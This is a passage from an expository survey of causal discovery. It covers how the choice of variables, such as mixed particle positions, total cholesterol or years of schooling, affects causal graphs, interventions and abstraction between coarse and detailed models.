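Here the interventions help, as theory predicts. But when Sprengel and Velten simulated 40 genes with realistic measurement noise, Mean Difference did best. It also tended to score highest on real melanoma cells, where most of the causal methods were close to random guessing on randomly chosen genes. On all 221 suppressed genes, the methods hardly agreed. For any two methods, at most 4.8% of the arrows found by either were found by both, so at most one method can be close to the true graph.

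### Judging a reported success

When a paper reports that a discovery method works, readers should check where the right answers came from. If they came from a simulation, the paper should also report results on rescaled data and the score of *sortnregress*, because a high score means little if sorting by variance achieves it too. Velev and Lessmann (2024) add, in *Interpretable, multi-dimensional Evaluation Framework for Causal Discovery from observational i.i.d. Data*, that most simulations satisfy the conditions under which the graph is identifiable, but that nobody can verify these conditions for a real system.

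Biological databases have different weaknesses. Some record where proteins attach to DNA, but *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) points out that attachment does not show that the protein changes a gene's activity. The ranking of methods can also depend on the data used to score them. When Song and colleagues scored Mean Difference and PSGRN on withheld leukaemia cells, Mean Difference was slightly ahead, but it was clearly behind when they used databases.

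A comparison between observational and interventional data should use the same number of records for each, but the one by Sachs and colleagues did not. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) matches the numbers by giving the observational methods twice as many control cells.

The choice of score also matters. Velev and Lessmann complain that studies use different measures, so that different methods come out best. A common measure is the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph. This counts all mistakes equally, but some matter much more than others for predicting interventions. If a graph has an extra arrow that agrees with the true causal order, its estimated strength will be about zero in a large data set, and the predictions will still be right. Reversing the only arrow between two variables makes the predictions wrong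 for interventions on either of them.

The most informative test is to predict the result of an intervention that is not in the data, as Sachs and colleagues did for Erk and Akt. If the data already include the effect of suppressing a gene, a method can report that effect without a causal graph.

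## Two particles: one system, two sets of variables

Two very different sets of variables can describe the same system equally fully. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes asks how the choice between them affects causal inference. Variables that mix others together, such as height plus weight and height minus weight, cause trouble. Nobody would choose to describe people that way, but in some fields researchers can't easily tell whether their variables are similar mixtures. Extraversion might mix several more basic traits, and brain researchers who group thousands of tiny regions into larger ones might be combining parts that do different things.

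### Positions and mixtures

Spirtes imagines a large collection of pairs of particles. Each particle has a position on a line, P₁ for the first and P₂ for the second. Across the collection, P₁ and P₂ are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A particle stays where it is until something moves it, and moving one has no effect on the other. The causal graph therefore has no arrow between P₁ and P₂.

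Now suppose someone describes each pair by two other numbers:

C = 2P₁ + P₂,

D = P₁ + 2P₂.

This description contains the same information, because we can always work back to the positions:

P₁ = (2C − D)/3,

P₂ = (2D − C)/3.

But C and D are strongly correlated. Their covariance is

2 var(P₁) + 2 var(P₂) + 5 cov(P₁, P₂) = 2 + 2 + 0 = 4,

and each has variance 4 + 1 = 5, so the correlation is 4/5 = 0.8.

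By Reichenbach's principle, either C or D must cause the other, or something must cause both. On Spirtes's account, neither is true. If something changes C at one moment without changing D, both then keep their values, so D never responds to C. C doesn't respond to D either. The positions are not common causes, though they look like them, because in Spirtes's models causes come before their effects, and the value of C at noon is only an arithmetical combination of the positions at noon. Nothing else in the system could be a common cause.

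So the causal Markov condition fails for C and D. Spirtes argues that we can't save it by exempting logically related variables, because C and D are not logically related in any ordinary sense. Each can take any value, whatever the value of the other. They are related only through the positions. If that made them logically related, P₁ and P₂ would be too, since we can calculate them from C and D.

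The correlation comes from how the particles started out. Whatever put them in place set the two positions independently, which amounts to setting C and D together.

Spirtes restores the Markov condition by drawing a double-headed arrow between C and D. Such an arrow normally stands for a hidden common cause, but here it can also mean that the two variables are mixtures of independent ones. Allowing for mixtures makes correlations much less informative. In linear systems with normal noise, mixing can produce any correlation, so a correlation no longer shows that two variables have any causal connection. Yes-or-no variables are less of a problem, because there are only a few ways to mix two of them without losing information, and these can produce only a few of the possible associations.

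### Changing one variable alone

Interventions also look different in the new description, where intervening on C alone means moving both particles in a coordinated way. Suppose C = 1 and D = 3, which puts the particles at P₁ = −1/3 and P₂ = 5/3. If C drops to 0 while D stays at 3, the first particle moves to −1 and the second to 2.

Conversely, intervening on one position alone changes both C and D. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 and leaving the second where it is changes C to 3 and D to 6.

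Whether an action changes "only C" depends on which variable C is paired with. In the first example, we could have lowered C to 0 while keeping P₂ fixed rather than D. The first particle would then have moved to −5/6, and D would have dropped to 2.5.

The table gives the changes that four actions produce. It includes a third description, by the sum and difference of the positions, which will be useful later.

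| Action | P₁, P₂ | C, D | P₁ + P₂, P₂ − P₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move particle 1 by 3 | +3, 0 | +6, +3 | +3, −3 |
| Move particle 2 by 3 | 0, +3 | +3, +6 | +3, +3 |
| Wind moves both by 3 | +3, +3 | +9, +9 | +6, 0 |
| Move particle 1 by 2 and particle 2 by −1 | +2, −1 | +3, 0 | +1, −3 |

The first two actions each change a single variable in the first description, the third does so in the last description, and the fourth does so only for C and D.

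### An arrow that becomes a loop

The particles have no effect on each other. If one variable does affect another, the same redescription makes the causal graph more complicated. Spirtes considers a system in which A causes B. At each step, A takes the value of a background factor e_A, and B takes three times the previous value of A, plus another background factor e_B:

new A = e_A,

new B = 3A + e_B.

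Let C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B. By the same algebra as before, 3A = 2C − D, so

new C = 2e_A + e_B + 2C − D,

new D = e_A + 2e_B + 4C − 2D.

Suppose that e_A = 1 and e_B = 0, and that everything starts at zero.

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The system settles after two steps. From then on, the new values equal the old ones, and we can solve the equations for C and D. With e_C = 2e_A + e_B and e_D = e_A + 2e_B, this gives

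C = D − e_C,

D = (4/3)C + (1/3)e_D.

Each variable now appears in the other's equation, so the graph has a loop between C and D, even though B never affects A. The loop arises because changing C while D stays fixed changes A, which then changes B, and B is part of both C and D. Changing D while C stays fixed also changes A, with similar results.

Economists and others often use equations like these for systems in which a disturbance goes round a loop until it dies out. Here, each trip round the loop would multiply a disturbance by 4/3, so under that interpretation it would grow forever, but the actual system settles almost at once.

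A researcher who measured C and D would have a much harder task than one who measured A and B. The PC algorithm would be unreliable because the graph has a loop and its background factors are correlated (e_C and e_D both contain e_A and e_B). FCI can handle correlated background factors and another algorithm can handle loops, but when Spirtes wrote the paper, no known algorithm provably handled both. Hyttinen, Hoyer and colleagues later presented one in *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (2013), but a version published a year later could handle only about seven measured variables.

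Faithfulness also fails. Suppose there are two independent magnets, one that moves only the first particle and one that moves only the second. Each magnet affects both C and D, so we would expect the magnets to become dependent once we know C and D, just as rain and the sprinkler become dependent once we know the pavement is wet. But knowing C and D is the same as knowing both positions, and given the positions the magnets are still independent. The data therefore contain an independence that the C–D graph does not imply. Under faithfulness this would count as a coincidence, even though we have only changed the variables.

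### Linear models in general

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to linear causal models of any size. Let x be the list of variables, e the list of background factors, and B a table containing the strength of every arrow. Then

x = Bx + e.

If T is any way of mixing the variables that can be undone, the new variables are y = Tx, and

y = (TBT⁻¹)y + Te.

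The redescribed system is also a linear causal model, with a new table of arrow strengths and new background factors that are usually correlated. Both tables have the same eigenvalues, the numbers that determine whether repeated steps settle down or grow, so the redescribed system settles whenever the original does.

Eberhardt's title comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Grue seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with grue and bleen would need a date to define green. Likewise, C and D look artificial when we define them by the positions, and so do the positions when we define them by C and D.

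Eberhardt argues that interventions need not single out one set of variables as the right one, even if the system reaches an equilibrium after every intervention. Experiments can also fail to identify the causal structure when the variables are fixed from the start. Eberhardt's *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (2013) gives an example of two such structures that remain indistinguishable after every possible experiment.

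### Could one set be the right one?

Most people feel that the positions are the real variables and that C and D are a strange way of talking about them. One reason is that the particles are in different places, so someone can move the first without going near the second. To set C to 0 without changing D, someone has to put the first particle at −D/3 and the second at 2D/3, and both numbers depend on where both particles were. Spirtes writes that no mechanism could do this reliably, because a signal would have to travel between the particles faster than light. That seems too strong for particles that stay put, since someone could measure both positions first and move the particles later. But they would still have to coordinate the two moves, which isn't necessary when moving only one particle.

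Spirtes doubts that this argument helps the sciences that need causal discovery most. Inflation and GDP are not in separate places, and neither are intelligence and personality. People who pass a law or offer a therapy usually don't know whether they are changing only one variable. A causal prediction also doesn't depend on whether anyone could make the intervention on purpose. If C changed alone by accident, a correct model of C and D would still predict what happened next.

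The actions that people can take might be a better guide to choosing variables than space. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) proves that such actions can be enough to identify the underlying variables. It assumes that these variables have a joint normal distribution and that researchers see only measurements that mix them in an unknown, possibly very complicated way. The data then identify the variables if each experiment intervenes on just one of them, even if nobody knows which one.

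The result depends on the assumption about the experiments. The method will find the positions if the experiments move one particle at a time, but it will find their sum and difference if the experiments are winds that change only the sum and stretches that change only the difference. A researcher who does not know which kind of experiment took place cannot use the theorem to choose between the two sets of variables.

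Eberhardt also explores whether a preference for simpler causal systems could select the variables. Simplicity favours the positions over C and D, because the positions need no double-headed arrow, and it favours A → B over a loop. But the sum and difference of the positions are just as simple as the positions. Neither affects the other, and when the positions have normal distributions with equal variances, their sum and difference are also independent. Infinitely many other mixtures would be just as simple.

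Simplicity works better if the distributions aren't normal. Suppose each position is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The sum and difference are still uncorrelated, but they are now dependent, because if the sum is close to 2, both positions must be close to 1 and the difference must be close to 0. The positions are now the only pair of linear mixtures that are independent, apart from changes of scale or order. LiNGAM relies on the same fact when it separates the noise terms in its data.

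Mixing variables made the first system more complicated, but sometimes variables that combine two objects are simpler to work with than variables that describe one object each. If a spring joins two equal particles, the position of each affects the other. Their midpoint and the distance between them do not affect each other, so physicists usually work with those.

### Woodward's criteria

In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) agrees that different variables can lead to different causal conclusions but argues that some choices are better than others. People choose the goal of their inquiry, but if that goal is causal explanation, Woodward thinks the system determines which variables serve it well. The table applies several of his criteria to the three descriptions.

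| Criterion | Positions | C and D | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each variable can take any value, whatever the other is | yes | yes | yes |
| The causal Markov condition holds | yes | no | yes |
| The graph needs few connections | yes | no | yes |
| People can easily change one variable alone | yes | no | no |

The first criterion excludes sets such as P₁, P₂ and C, where any two values fix the third, but it does not help here. The next two count against C and D, but the sum and difference satisfy both. Only the last criterion selects the positions, and it would select different variables if people could only turn on a fan and not touch the particles.

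Woodward also prefers relationships that remain stable when circumstances change. Suppose the first particles become more spread out, so that the variance of P₁ rises from 1 to 4. The positions are still independent, but the sum and difference now have a correlation of −0.6, so the positions seem to be the better variables. But if winds of varying strength instead start to push both particles of a pair the same way, the positions become correlated while the sum and difference remain independent. Which variables have the more stable relationship therefore depends on what tends to happen to the particles.

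A further requirement is that interventions on a variable should be well defined. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* attributes this requirement to Woodward and to several statisticians and epidemiologists. All three descriptions meet it, because the values of both variables determine where both particles go, but variables that discard information may not meet it.

Some philosophers object that choosing variables by what people can manipulate makes causation depend on human abilities. Woodward replies that scientists do choose variables this way, and that it makes sense to use variables whose effects we can learn by changing and measuring them. Physics can also often explain why people control some quantities and not others. The pressure of a gas stays steady long enough to measure and adjust, unlike most other quantities one could define from the motions of its molecules.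 I think this is a good answer for gases, but psychologists have no comparable theory of which traits a therapy can change one at a time.

### When an experiment can refute a causal model

If the right variables depend on which actions change which variables, we need a way to tell what an action has changed. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that this is harder than it seems. The paper opens with an imaginary conversation between Omar, who has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and wants to know which causes the other, and Sofia, who is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will vary as it did before.

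Omar tries something, but B does not stay at 5, so Sofia asks for another attempt. This time B is always 5, but A is always 1, and Sofia objects that Omar must have intervened on A as well. On the third attempt the prediction comes true, and Sofia takes this as proof that A causes B. But she would have dismissed any other result as a badly performed intervention. Someone who believed that B causes A could likewise dismiss the third result by insisting that Omar had also intervened on A.

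Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a very natural definition of an intervention makes this unavoidable. Suppose an action counts as an intervention on B if it meets three conditions:

- it changes B in the intended way;
- it leaves the way each other variable depends on its direct causes as it was;
- it creates no dependence that the causal graph rules out.

In a causal graph, the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes determine the joint probabilities of all the variables. An action can therefore meet all three conditions only if its results are exactly what the model predicts. An action with different results doesn't count as that intervention, so no experiment can rule out any causal graph that fits the observational data, even when two such graphs have arrows pointing in opposite directions.

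One might hope for a cleverer definition, but Jørgensen and colleagues show that four reasonable demands already lead to the same problem:

1. If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. An action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
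4. An action that creates a dependence the graph rules out does not count as any intervention.

To see why, take any action that counts as some intervention. The fourth demand requires its results to fit the graph, so some intervention in the model, perhaps a complicated one on every variable at once, predicts them exactly. The third demand allows us to add this intervention to our list without affecting how the action counted before. The action counts as the added intervention by the first demand, and the two interventions must predict the same results by the second. The original intervention's prediction was therefore correct, and the same reasoning applies to every action and every model.

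Investigating what the action did requires knowing what it causes, so it doesn't solve the problem. Baumgartner (2009), in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, argues that defining causes by interventions and interventions by causes leads to an infinite regress, in which each causal claim needs another to support it. Baumgartner does not think this generally undermines methods like those of Spirtes and Pearl, which often work better than the alternatives. Jørgensen and colleagues note that artificial neural networks are an exception, because people built them as causal models and know exactly what it means to set the value of a neuron.

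For most systems, then, one has to give up at least one of the four demands. A simple way to do this is to assume that each action interferes with only one variable. If an action sets B, it counts as an intervention on B whatever else it does, and the model has to predict all the results. This violates the second demand, because an action that changes two variables counts as an intervention on each.

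Under this rule, experiments on the particles can refute a model. Suppose people can only move one particle at a time. To fit the observational data, a model in which C causes D must have D rise by 0.8 on average for each unit of C. Moving the first particle by 3 raises C by 6, so the model predicts that D will rise by 4.8. D rises by 3, so the model is wrong. If D causes C, C should rise by 2.4, but it rises by 6. Spirtes's double-headed arrow fails too, because it implies that intervening on either variable leaves the other unchanged. The model with two unconnected positions is consistent with the experiment.

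But a single gust of wind that moved both particles would also refute that model. So it isn't enough that each experiment in the data changed one variable, because an untried action might change two. Jørgensen and colleagues also show that the rule can reverse an arrow. In their example, X is like a fair coin toss and causes Y to match it 60% of the time. Every available way of setting Y happens to make X match it 60% of the time, and every available way of setting X leaves Y at fifty-fifty. The rule then refutes the true arrow from X to Y and accepts one from Y to X. All the available actions would work like this only by a strange coincidence, and other researchers have suggested that causal models should assume such coincidences don't happen.

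Another option is to count only the simplest action that sets a variable to the chosen value. Suppose researchers pay people to smoke a pack over a week, and some of the smokers also start exercising to make up for it. The results then don't show what smoking does to the heart. Nobody can smoke and keep everything else the same, because smokers also carry lighters and take breaks, but smoking without the new exercise routine is clearly the simpler change.

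It is not always easy to judge which action is simplest. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine someone who can go to any of six places, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the places on the left bring a reward and the third brings a penalty. If the person normally picks a place at random, going left brings a reward two thirds of the time. A model that contains only "left or right" and "reward" therefore predicts a two-thirds chance of a reward for anyone sent left. That prediction is right if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three places at random. It is wrong if the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, because the nearest place on the left is the one with the penalty.

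## Total cholesterol: a sum of two opposite causes

An intervention that sets a variable to some value is ambiguous if there are several ways to reach that value and they have different effects, as with going left in the last example. The standard example is total cholesterol, which is roughly the sum of the cholesterol in two kinds of particle in the blood, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). You can't work out the two parts from the total, whereas you can work out the two positions from C and D in the particle example.

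Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, recount that researchers once gave patients various diets to raise or lower their total cholesterol. Some of these experiments found that higher cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found that it led to less. The explanation they give is that LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects. (The benefits of HDL now look doubtful, because drugs that raise it have mostly failed to prevent heart disease. The example below is hypothetical, so this doesn't affect it.)

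### Seeing "medium" and setting "medium"

Spirtes and Scheines imagine a population in which 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. Total cholesterol is low if neither is high, medium if exactly one is, and high if both are.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease | Share of people with these levels and heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
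| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.192 |
| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.256 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.024 |

The last column adds up to 0.484, so about 48% of the population have heart disease. Among people with medium cholesterol,

P(heart disease | medium) = (0.012 + 0.256) / (0.12 + 0.32) ≈ 0.61.

Suppose a doctor sets everyone's total cholesterol to medium. 10% will have heart disease if the treatment gives them high HDL and low LDL, but 80% will if it gives them low HDL and high LDL. The observed 61% is an average of these two figures, weighted by how common each combination is. There is no hidden common cause, so the difference between observing a medium total and setting one comes entirely from the choice of variable.

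Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to report the effect of medium cholesterol. A researcher could give both figures, average them using the probabilities of the two routes, or return "can't tell". The fourth option, which they call misleading, is to give one figure as though it were the only one.

A randomised trial gives the misleading answer. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets a drug, and the drug brings patients to medium cholesterol through high LDL in a share *q* of cases and through high HDL in the rest. The risk in the treated group is then

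0.1 + 0.7*q*,

which can be anything from 10% to 80%. More patients would only make the estimate more precise. Every treated patient would have medium cholesterol, as the researchers intended, and nothing in the trial would indicate that the result depended on the drug.

Comparing a trial with ordinary records from the same population can sometimes reveal the problem. About 27% of people have both medium cholesterol and heart disease. If total cholesterol were a well-behaved variable, setting it to medium would change nothing for them, so the overall risk couldn't fall below 27%. A trial that found 10% would show that something was wrong. But the same reasoning allows a risk of up to 83%, so a trial that found 80% wouldn't reveal the problem.

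### When the route makes no difference

In their second example, Spirtes and Scheines change the risk of heart disease to 0.1 if neither kind of cholesterol is high, 0.3 if exactly one is, and 0.8 if both are. HDL is now harmful too, and the risk depends only on total cholesterol. Setting total cholesterol to medium gives a risk of 0.3, whichever kind is high.

To see what a discovery algorithm could learn, they add two more diseases. High HDL raises the risk of Disease 1 from 20% to 90%, and high LDL raises the risk of Disease 2 from 30% to 80%. A researcher has data on the three diseases and total cholesterol, but not on HDL or LDL, and allows for hidden common causes. The table shows what the researcher can reliably conclude if all interventions are unambiguous and if some may be ambiguous.

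| Effect | Example 1, unambiguous | Example 1, perhaps ambiguous | Example 2, unambiguous | Example 2, perhaps ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease 1 or 2 on the other | none | none | none | none |
| Disease 1 or 2 on total cholesterol or heart disease | can't tell | can't tell | can't tell | can't tell |
| Total cholesterol on Disease 1 or 2 | none | can't tell | none | can't tell |
| Total cholesterol on heart disease | can't tell | can't tell | same as the observed risk | same as the observed risk |
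| Heart disease on Disease 1 or 2 | none | can't tell | none | none |
| Heart disease on total cholesterol | can't tell | can't tell | none | none |

If interventions may be ambiguous, ten of the twelve effects are undecided in the first example and six in the second. The four that are no longer undecided are the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease and the three effects of heart disease on the other variables.

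They disappear because the second example, like the pavement log, has the independences of a Y structure. Diseases 1 and 2 correspond to rain and the sprinkler, total cholesterol to the wet pavement, and heart disease to slipperiness. Once we know the total, Diseases 1 and 2 carry no further information about heart disease. In the first example they do, and the data don't rule out that heart disease is itself a sum of two hidden parts.

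The entries for Diseases 1 and 2 show that when a researcher overlooks the ambiguity of total cholesterol, the algorithm finds that it has no effect on either disease. But a doctor who raised patients' total cholesterol from low to medium by raising their HDL would increase their risk of Disease 1 from 20% to 90%.

Ordinary faithfulness would exclude the second example. HDL and LDL both affect heart disease, and the causal graph doesn't imply that they become irrelevant once we know the total. They become irrelevant only because the two middle risks are exactly equal. Assuming faithfulness means treating this equality as a coincidence, and so assuming that the effect of a total always depends on how it is made up. But such equalities can have a good explanation. For example, the alarm in an overloaded lift responds to the passengers' total weight, whoever they are. Spirtes and Scheines therefore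 modify faithfulness to allow independences of this kind.

Existing algorithms still work for these two examples if we interpret their output a little more cautiously. If Diseases 1 and 2 were dependent, but independent given some other measured variable, no simple reinterpretation would be both safe and informative. Spirtes and Scheines found a warning sign in the data in every such case they examined, but they did not know in general when one would appear.

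### Mistaken arrows

*Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso) looks more closely at the arrows that algorithms get wrong. Diseases 1 and 2 are independent in the population, but not among people with the same total cholesterol. With the numbers above, among people with medium cholesterol, 49% of those with Disease 1 have Disease 2, compared with 78% of those without Disease 1. Two causes of one effect produce this pattern, so the PC algorithm returns Disease 1 → total cholesterol ← Disease 2. A doctor who believed this graph might try to lower patients' cholesterol by treating Disease 1.

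The same thing happens if the data contain a cause of one part of total cholesterol and an effect of the other. Suppose eating dairy raises LDL but not HDL. Eating dairy and Disease 1 are then independent, but dependent given total cholesterol, so PC again draws arrows from both into total cholesterol.

FCI gives a less definite result, which leaves open whether the diseases affect cholesterol or share a hidden cause with it. HDL could count as that hidden cause, since it raises both Disease 1 and the total. But the result still rules out total cholesterol as a cause of Disease 1. This would be true if someone could change the total without changing either part, which is impossible.

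Casini and colleagues point out that independence tests alone can't detect the problem, and they propose looking for independent sources of variation, as LiNGAM does. If the two diseases caused total cholesterol, it would normally also have random variation of its own. But if total cholesterol is only the sum of HDL and LDL, and each of these affects one of the diseases, all its variation comes from sources it shares with the diseases. Casini and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a variable with the independences above and no variation of its own must be a sum of this kind.

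This test is clever but would be hard to use. Measurement error in the blood test would count as variation of its own, and so would a third kind of cholesterol that affected neither disease. The sources must also not be normally distributed. The standard technique needs at least as many measured variables as sources, but the example has three measured variables and four sources (HDL, LDL and the separate noise in each disease).

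Some totals are safer than total cholesterol. Biologists often measure a gene's activity summed over all the cells in a sample. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) shows that such sums can destroy conditional independences but preserve them in linear systems. If each unit of activity in gene X adds the same amount to gene Y in every cell, the total for Y depends only on the total for X, not on which cells contributed.

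### The condition for a valid summary

Rubenstein and colleagues give a general condition for when a coarse causal model is consistent with a detailed one. Let τ be the rule that computes the coarse variables from the detailed ones. For each intervention *i* that we allow in the detailed model, let ω(*i*) be the matching intervention in the coarse model. The coarse model is an "exact transformation" of the detailed one if, for every allowed *i*,

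τ(detailed distribution after *i*) = coarse distribution after ω(*i*).

On the left, we intervene and then summarise the result, while on the right, we summarise the intervention and then carry it out in the coarse model. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) states the condition as the requirement that interventions and transformations commute. Doing nothing counts as an intervention here, so the coarse model must also fit the observational data.

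Setting HDL high and LDL low, or HDL low and LDL high, counts in both cases as setting total cholesterol to medium. In the first example, intervening and then summarising gives a risk of 0.1 in one case and 0.8 in the other. The coarse model has only one risk for medium cholesterol, so it can't match both. In the second example, both risks are 0.3, and the condition holds for total cholesterol and heart disease. It fails again if we add Disease 1, whose risk is 90% under one intervention and 20% under the other. So whether a total is a good variable depends on which other variables are in the model.

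Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that averages can work in linear models. Suppose a company advertises in two towns and has three shops. Each pound spent in the northern town adds £2 to sales at the first shop and £1 at the second. Each pound spent in the southern town adds £1 at the second shop and £2 at the third. Total sales rise by £3 for every pound spent, however the company divides its budget, so a model with only total spending and total sales is exact.

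This holds only for some interventions, such as setting both towns' budgets at once. If the company fixed only the northern budget, the southern one could still vary, so total spending would not be fixed. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their positive results would fail if they allowed more interventions. They also give no rule for choosing among several exact summaries, though other researchers have developed algorithms that learn summaries from data.

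Beckers and Halpern (2018) object in *Abstracting Causal Models* that the condition is too easy to meet when few interventions are allowed. Suppose that a lamp always copies a switch in one model, while the two are unrelated in another. Suppose also that we may only set the switch in the first model, and may only set both to the same position in the second. Each permitted action in one model then has the same result as the matching action in the other. By the definition above, each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though they disagree about whether the switch affects the lamp.

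Because the modeller could otherwise pair interventions however they like, Beckers and Halpern derive the pairing from the summary. A detailed intervention counts as "set the total to medium" only if the states it leaves possible, once summarised, are exactly those with a medium total. Beckers and Halpern also require the models to agree whatever the probabilities of the background factors, because well-chosen probabilities can make two unrelated models match.

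Their strictest version, which they expect to be the most useful, is called constructive abstraction. It sorts the detailed variables into separate groups, computes each coarse variable from one group, and drops any variables left over. Every intervention in the coarse model must also have a counterpart in the detailed one. Total cholesterol in the second example fits, with HDL and LDL as one group and heart disease as another.

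### Saying how the total changes

Few totals in medicine or economics would pass these tests. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (2024) that researchers should instead accept that the effect of a total depends on how someone changes it.

They illustrate this with two identical shops that each sell a £1 product and a £3 product, whose sales vary independently and by equal amounts. In both shops' records, each extra item sold goes with £2 more revenue on average. One owner increases total sales while keeping the usual mix of products at each total, and also finds £2. The other changes only the advertising for the £3 product, and finds £3. A difference like this between an experiment and the records usually means that a hidden common cause has distorted the records, but here there is no such cause. Whether an association is confounded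 therefore depends on how people change the total.

Zhu and colleagues call an intervention "natural" if it reproduces the mix of parts observed at each total. In the first cholesterol example, a natural intervention would reach medium total cholesterol through high LDL for 73% of people and high HDL for 27%, and the risk would be the observed 61%. This gives the question a definite answer, but the answer isn't much help to someone choosing a diet unless the diet produces the same mix.

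Whether the intervention really sets the parts also matters. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, warn that if "setting" a total merely means waiting for cases where it has the right value, any hidden common causes keep their influence, and the result is an observation rather than an intervention. They argue that every causal claim about a total presupposes some distribution over the ways of setting its parts, though researchers usually leave it unstated.

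They are mainly concerned with instrumental variables, a popular method for estimating effects from observational data. An instrument is something that affects the treatment, shares no causes with the outcome and influences the outcome only through the treatment. Economists have used quarter of birth as an instrument to study how schooling affects wages, because school-leaving laws let pupils born at some times of year leave with slightly less education. The effect of an extra year of schooling on wages is the instrument's effect on wages divided by its effect on years of schooling.

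But years of schooling are also a total. Suppose an extra year of kindergarten raises wages by 2% and an extra year of high school by 8%. If the instrument changes these by δ₁ and δ₂ years, the method estimates

(2δ₁ + 8δ₂) / (δ₁ + δ₂)

per cent. A school-leaving law affects only high school, so δ₁ = 0 and the estimate is 8%. A government that relied on this figure to add a year of kindergarten would get a quarter of the benefit it expected.

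Tsao and colleagues identify two main cases in which the estimate is right: when every part has the same effect per unit of the total, and when the policy changes the parts in the same proportions as the instrument did. They consider the first a very strong assumption about something like education, and think the second would take an extraordinary coincidence or detailed knowledge of how the instrument works. Outside these cases, the error has no upper limit, and data on the total alone generally can't show whether either condition holds.

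Even the direction of causation can depend on how the variables are changed. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes two pairs of variables in which causation runs in opposite directions. For example, wages might determine prices in one industry, while prices determine wages in another. A government that can act only on the first industry will find that average wages affect average prices and not the other way round, while one that can act only on the second will find the reverse.

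A practical response is to state which methods one means. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires modellers to specify how each coarse intervention changes the detailed variables, and measures how much accuracy the summary loses. Suppose every diet that doctors prescribe leads to medium cholesterol through LDL in 70% to 80% of patients. The formula for the trial then gives a risk between 59% and 66%, which may be precise enough, though the conclusion would apply only to those diets.

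### Well-defined interventions

In *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice*, the philosopher Zili Dong states the demand for well-defined interventions as two requirements. For X to serve as a cause of Y, X must have a reasonably determinate effect on Y under ideal interventions, and researchers must be able to infer that effect from the interventions they actually have.

Total cholesterol does not meet the first requirement, and no statistical adjustment can fix this. If we change the total while holding HDL fixed, we are only changing LDL. The remedy is to replace the total with its parts.

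Obesity, unlike total cholesterol, may have a definite effect. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that interventions on obesity are not well defined, because losing weight through exercise and losing it through diet would lead to different death rates. Dong replies that exercise also affects health in ways unrelated to weight. Suppose that, for the same weight loss, exercise prevents five deaths per thousand people and dieting prevents three. If exercise prevents two of the five through its other benefits, and dieting has no such benefits, the weight loss prevents three deaths per thousand either way. Obesity would then have a definite effect, and the death rates would differ because exercise changes something besides weight.

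This useful distinction counts against the common view that a variable is bad whenever different ways of changing it have different results. But it doesn't show that obesity is a good variable. Dong acknowledges that excess fat might damage health through several quite different mechanisms, in which case obesity would have the same problem as total cholesterol.

Dong also rejects the statistician Paul Holland's rule that only things that could be treatments in an experiment can be causes. The rule would exclude attributes such as mass and most features of the body, which scientists routinely treat as causes. But Dong thinks Pearl is too relaxed about race. People disagree about whether race consists of genes, ancestry, upbringing or some combination, so even an ideal intervention on it could mean changing different things.

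When a variable is only slightly ambiguous, Dong recommends weighing the ambiguity against the advantages of a coarse variable, which is often easier to measure and applies more widely. For example, biodiversity has no single effect on an ecosystem's stability, because species can interact in many ways. But it may still be a useful cause if one compares only ecosystems whose species interact similarly.

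Dong admits that this account is sketchy, and words like "reasonably" leave a lot to judgement. A more serious problem is that the first requirement is hard to check. Doctors who had never heard of LDL and HDL would see only that their trials disagreed. That could mean total cholesterol was a bad variable, or that some of the diets affected the heart in other ways. To find out which, they would need to know how cholesterol causes heart disease, which is what the trials were supposed to help them learn.

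## El Niño: finding variables in raw measurements

Doctors who measure only total cholesterol can't see that it combines two things with different effects. If they had more detailed measurements, such as the amount of every kind of particle in the blood, they could look for the differences between patients that matter for heart disease and ignore the rest. They would then get their variables from the analysis instead of choosing them beforehand. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) proposed a way to do this, called causal feature learning.

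### Grouping inputs by their consequences

The method sorts detailed inputs, such as pictures, into groups that go with the same chances of an outcome T. There are two ways to do this, because seeing an input differs from setting it. Inputs i and j are in the same observational group if

P(T | i) = P(T | j),

and in the same causal group if

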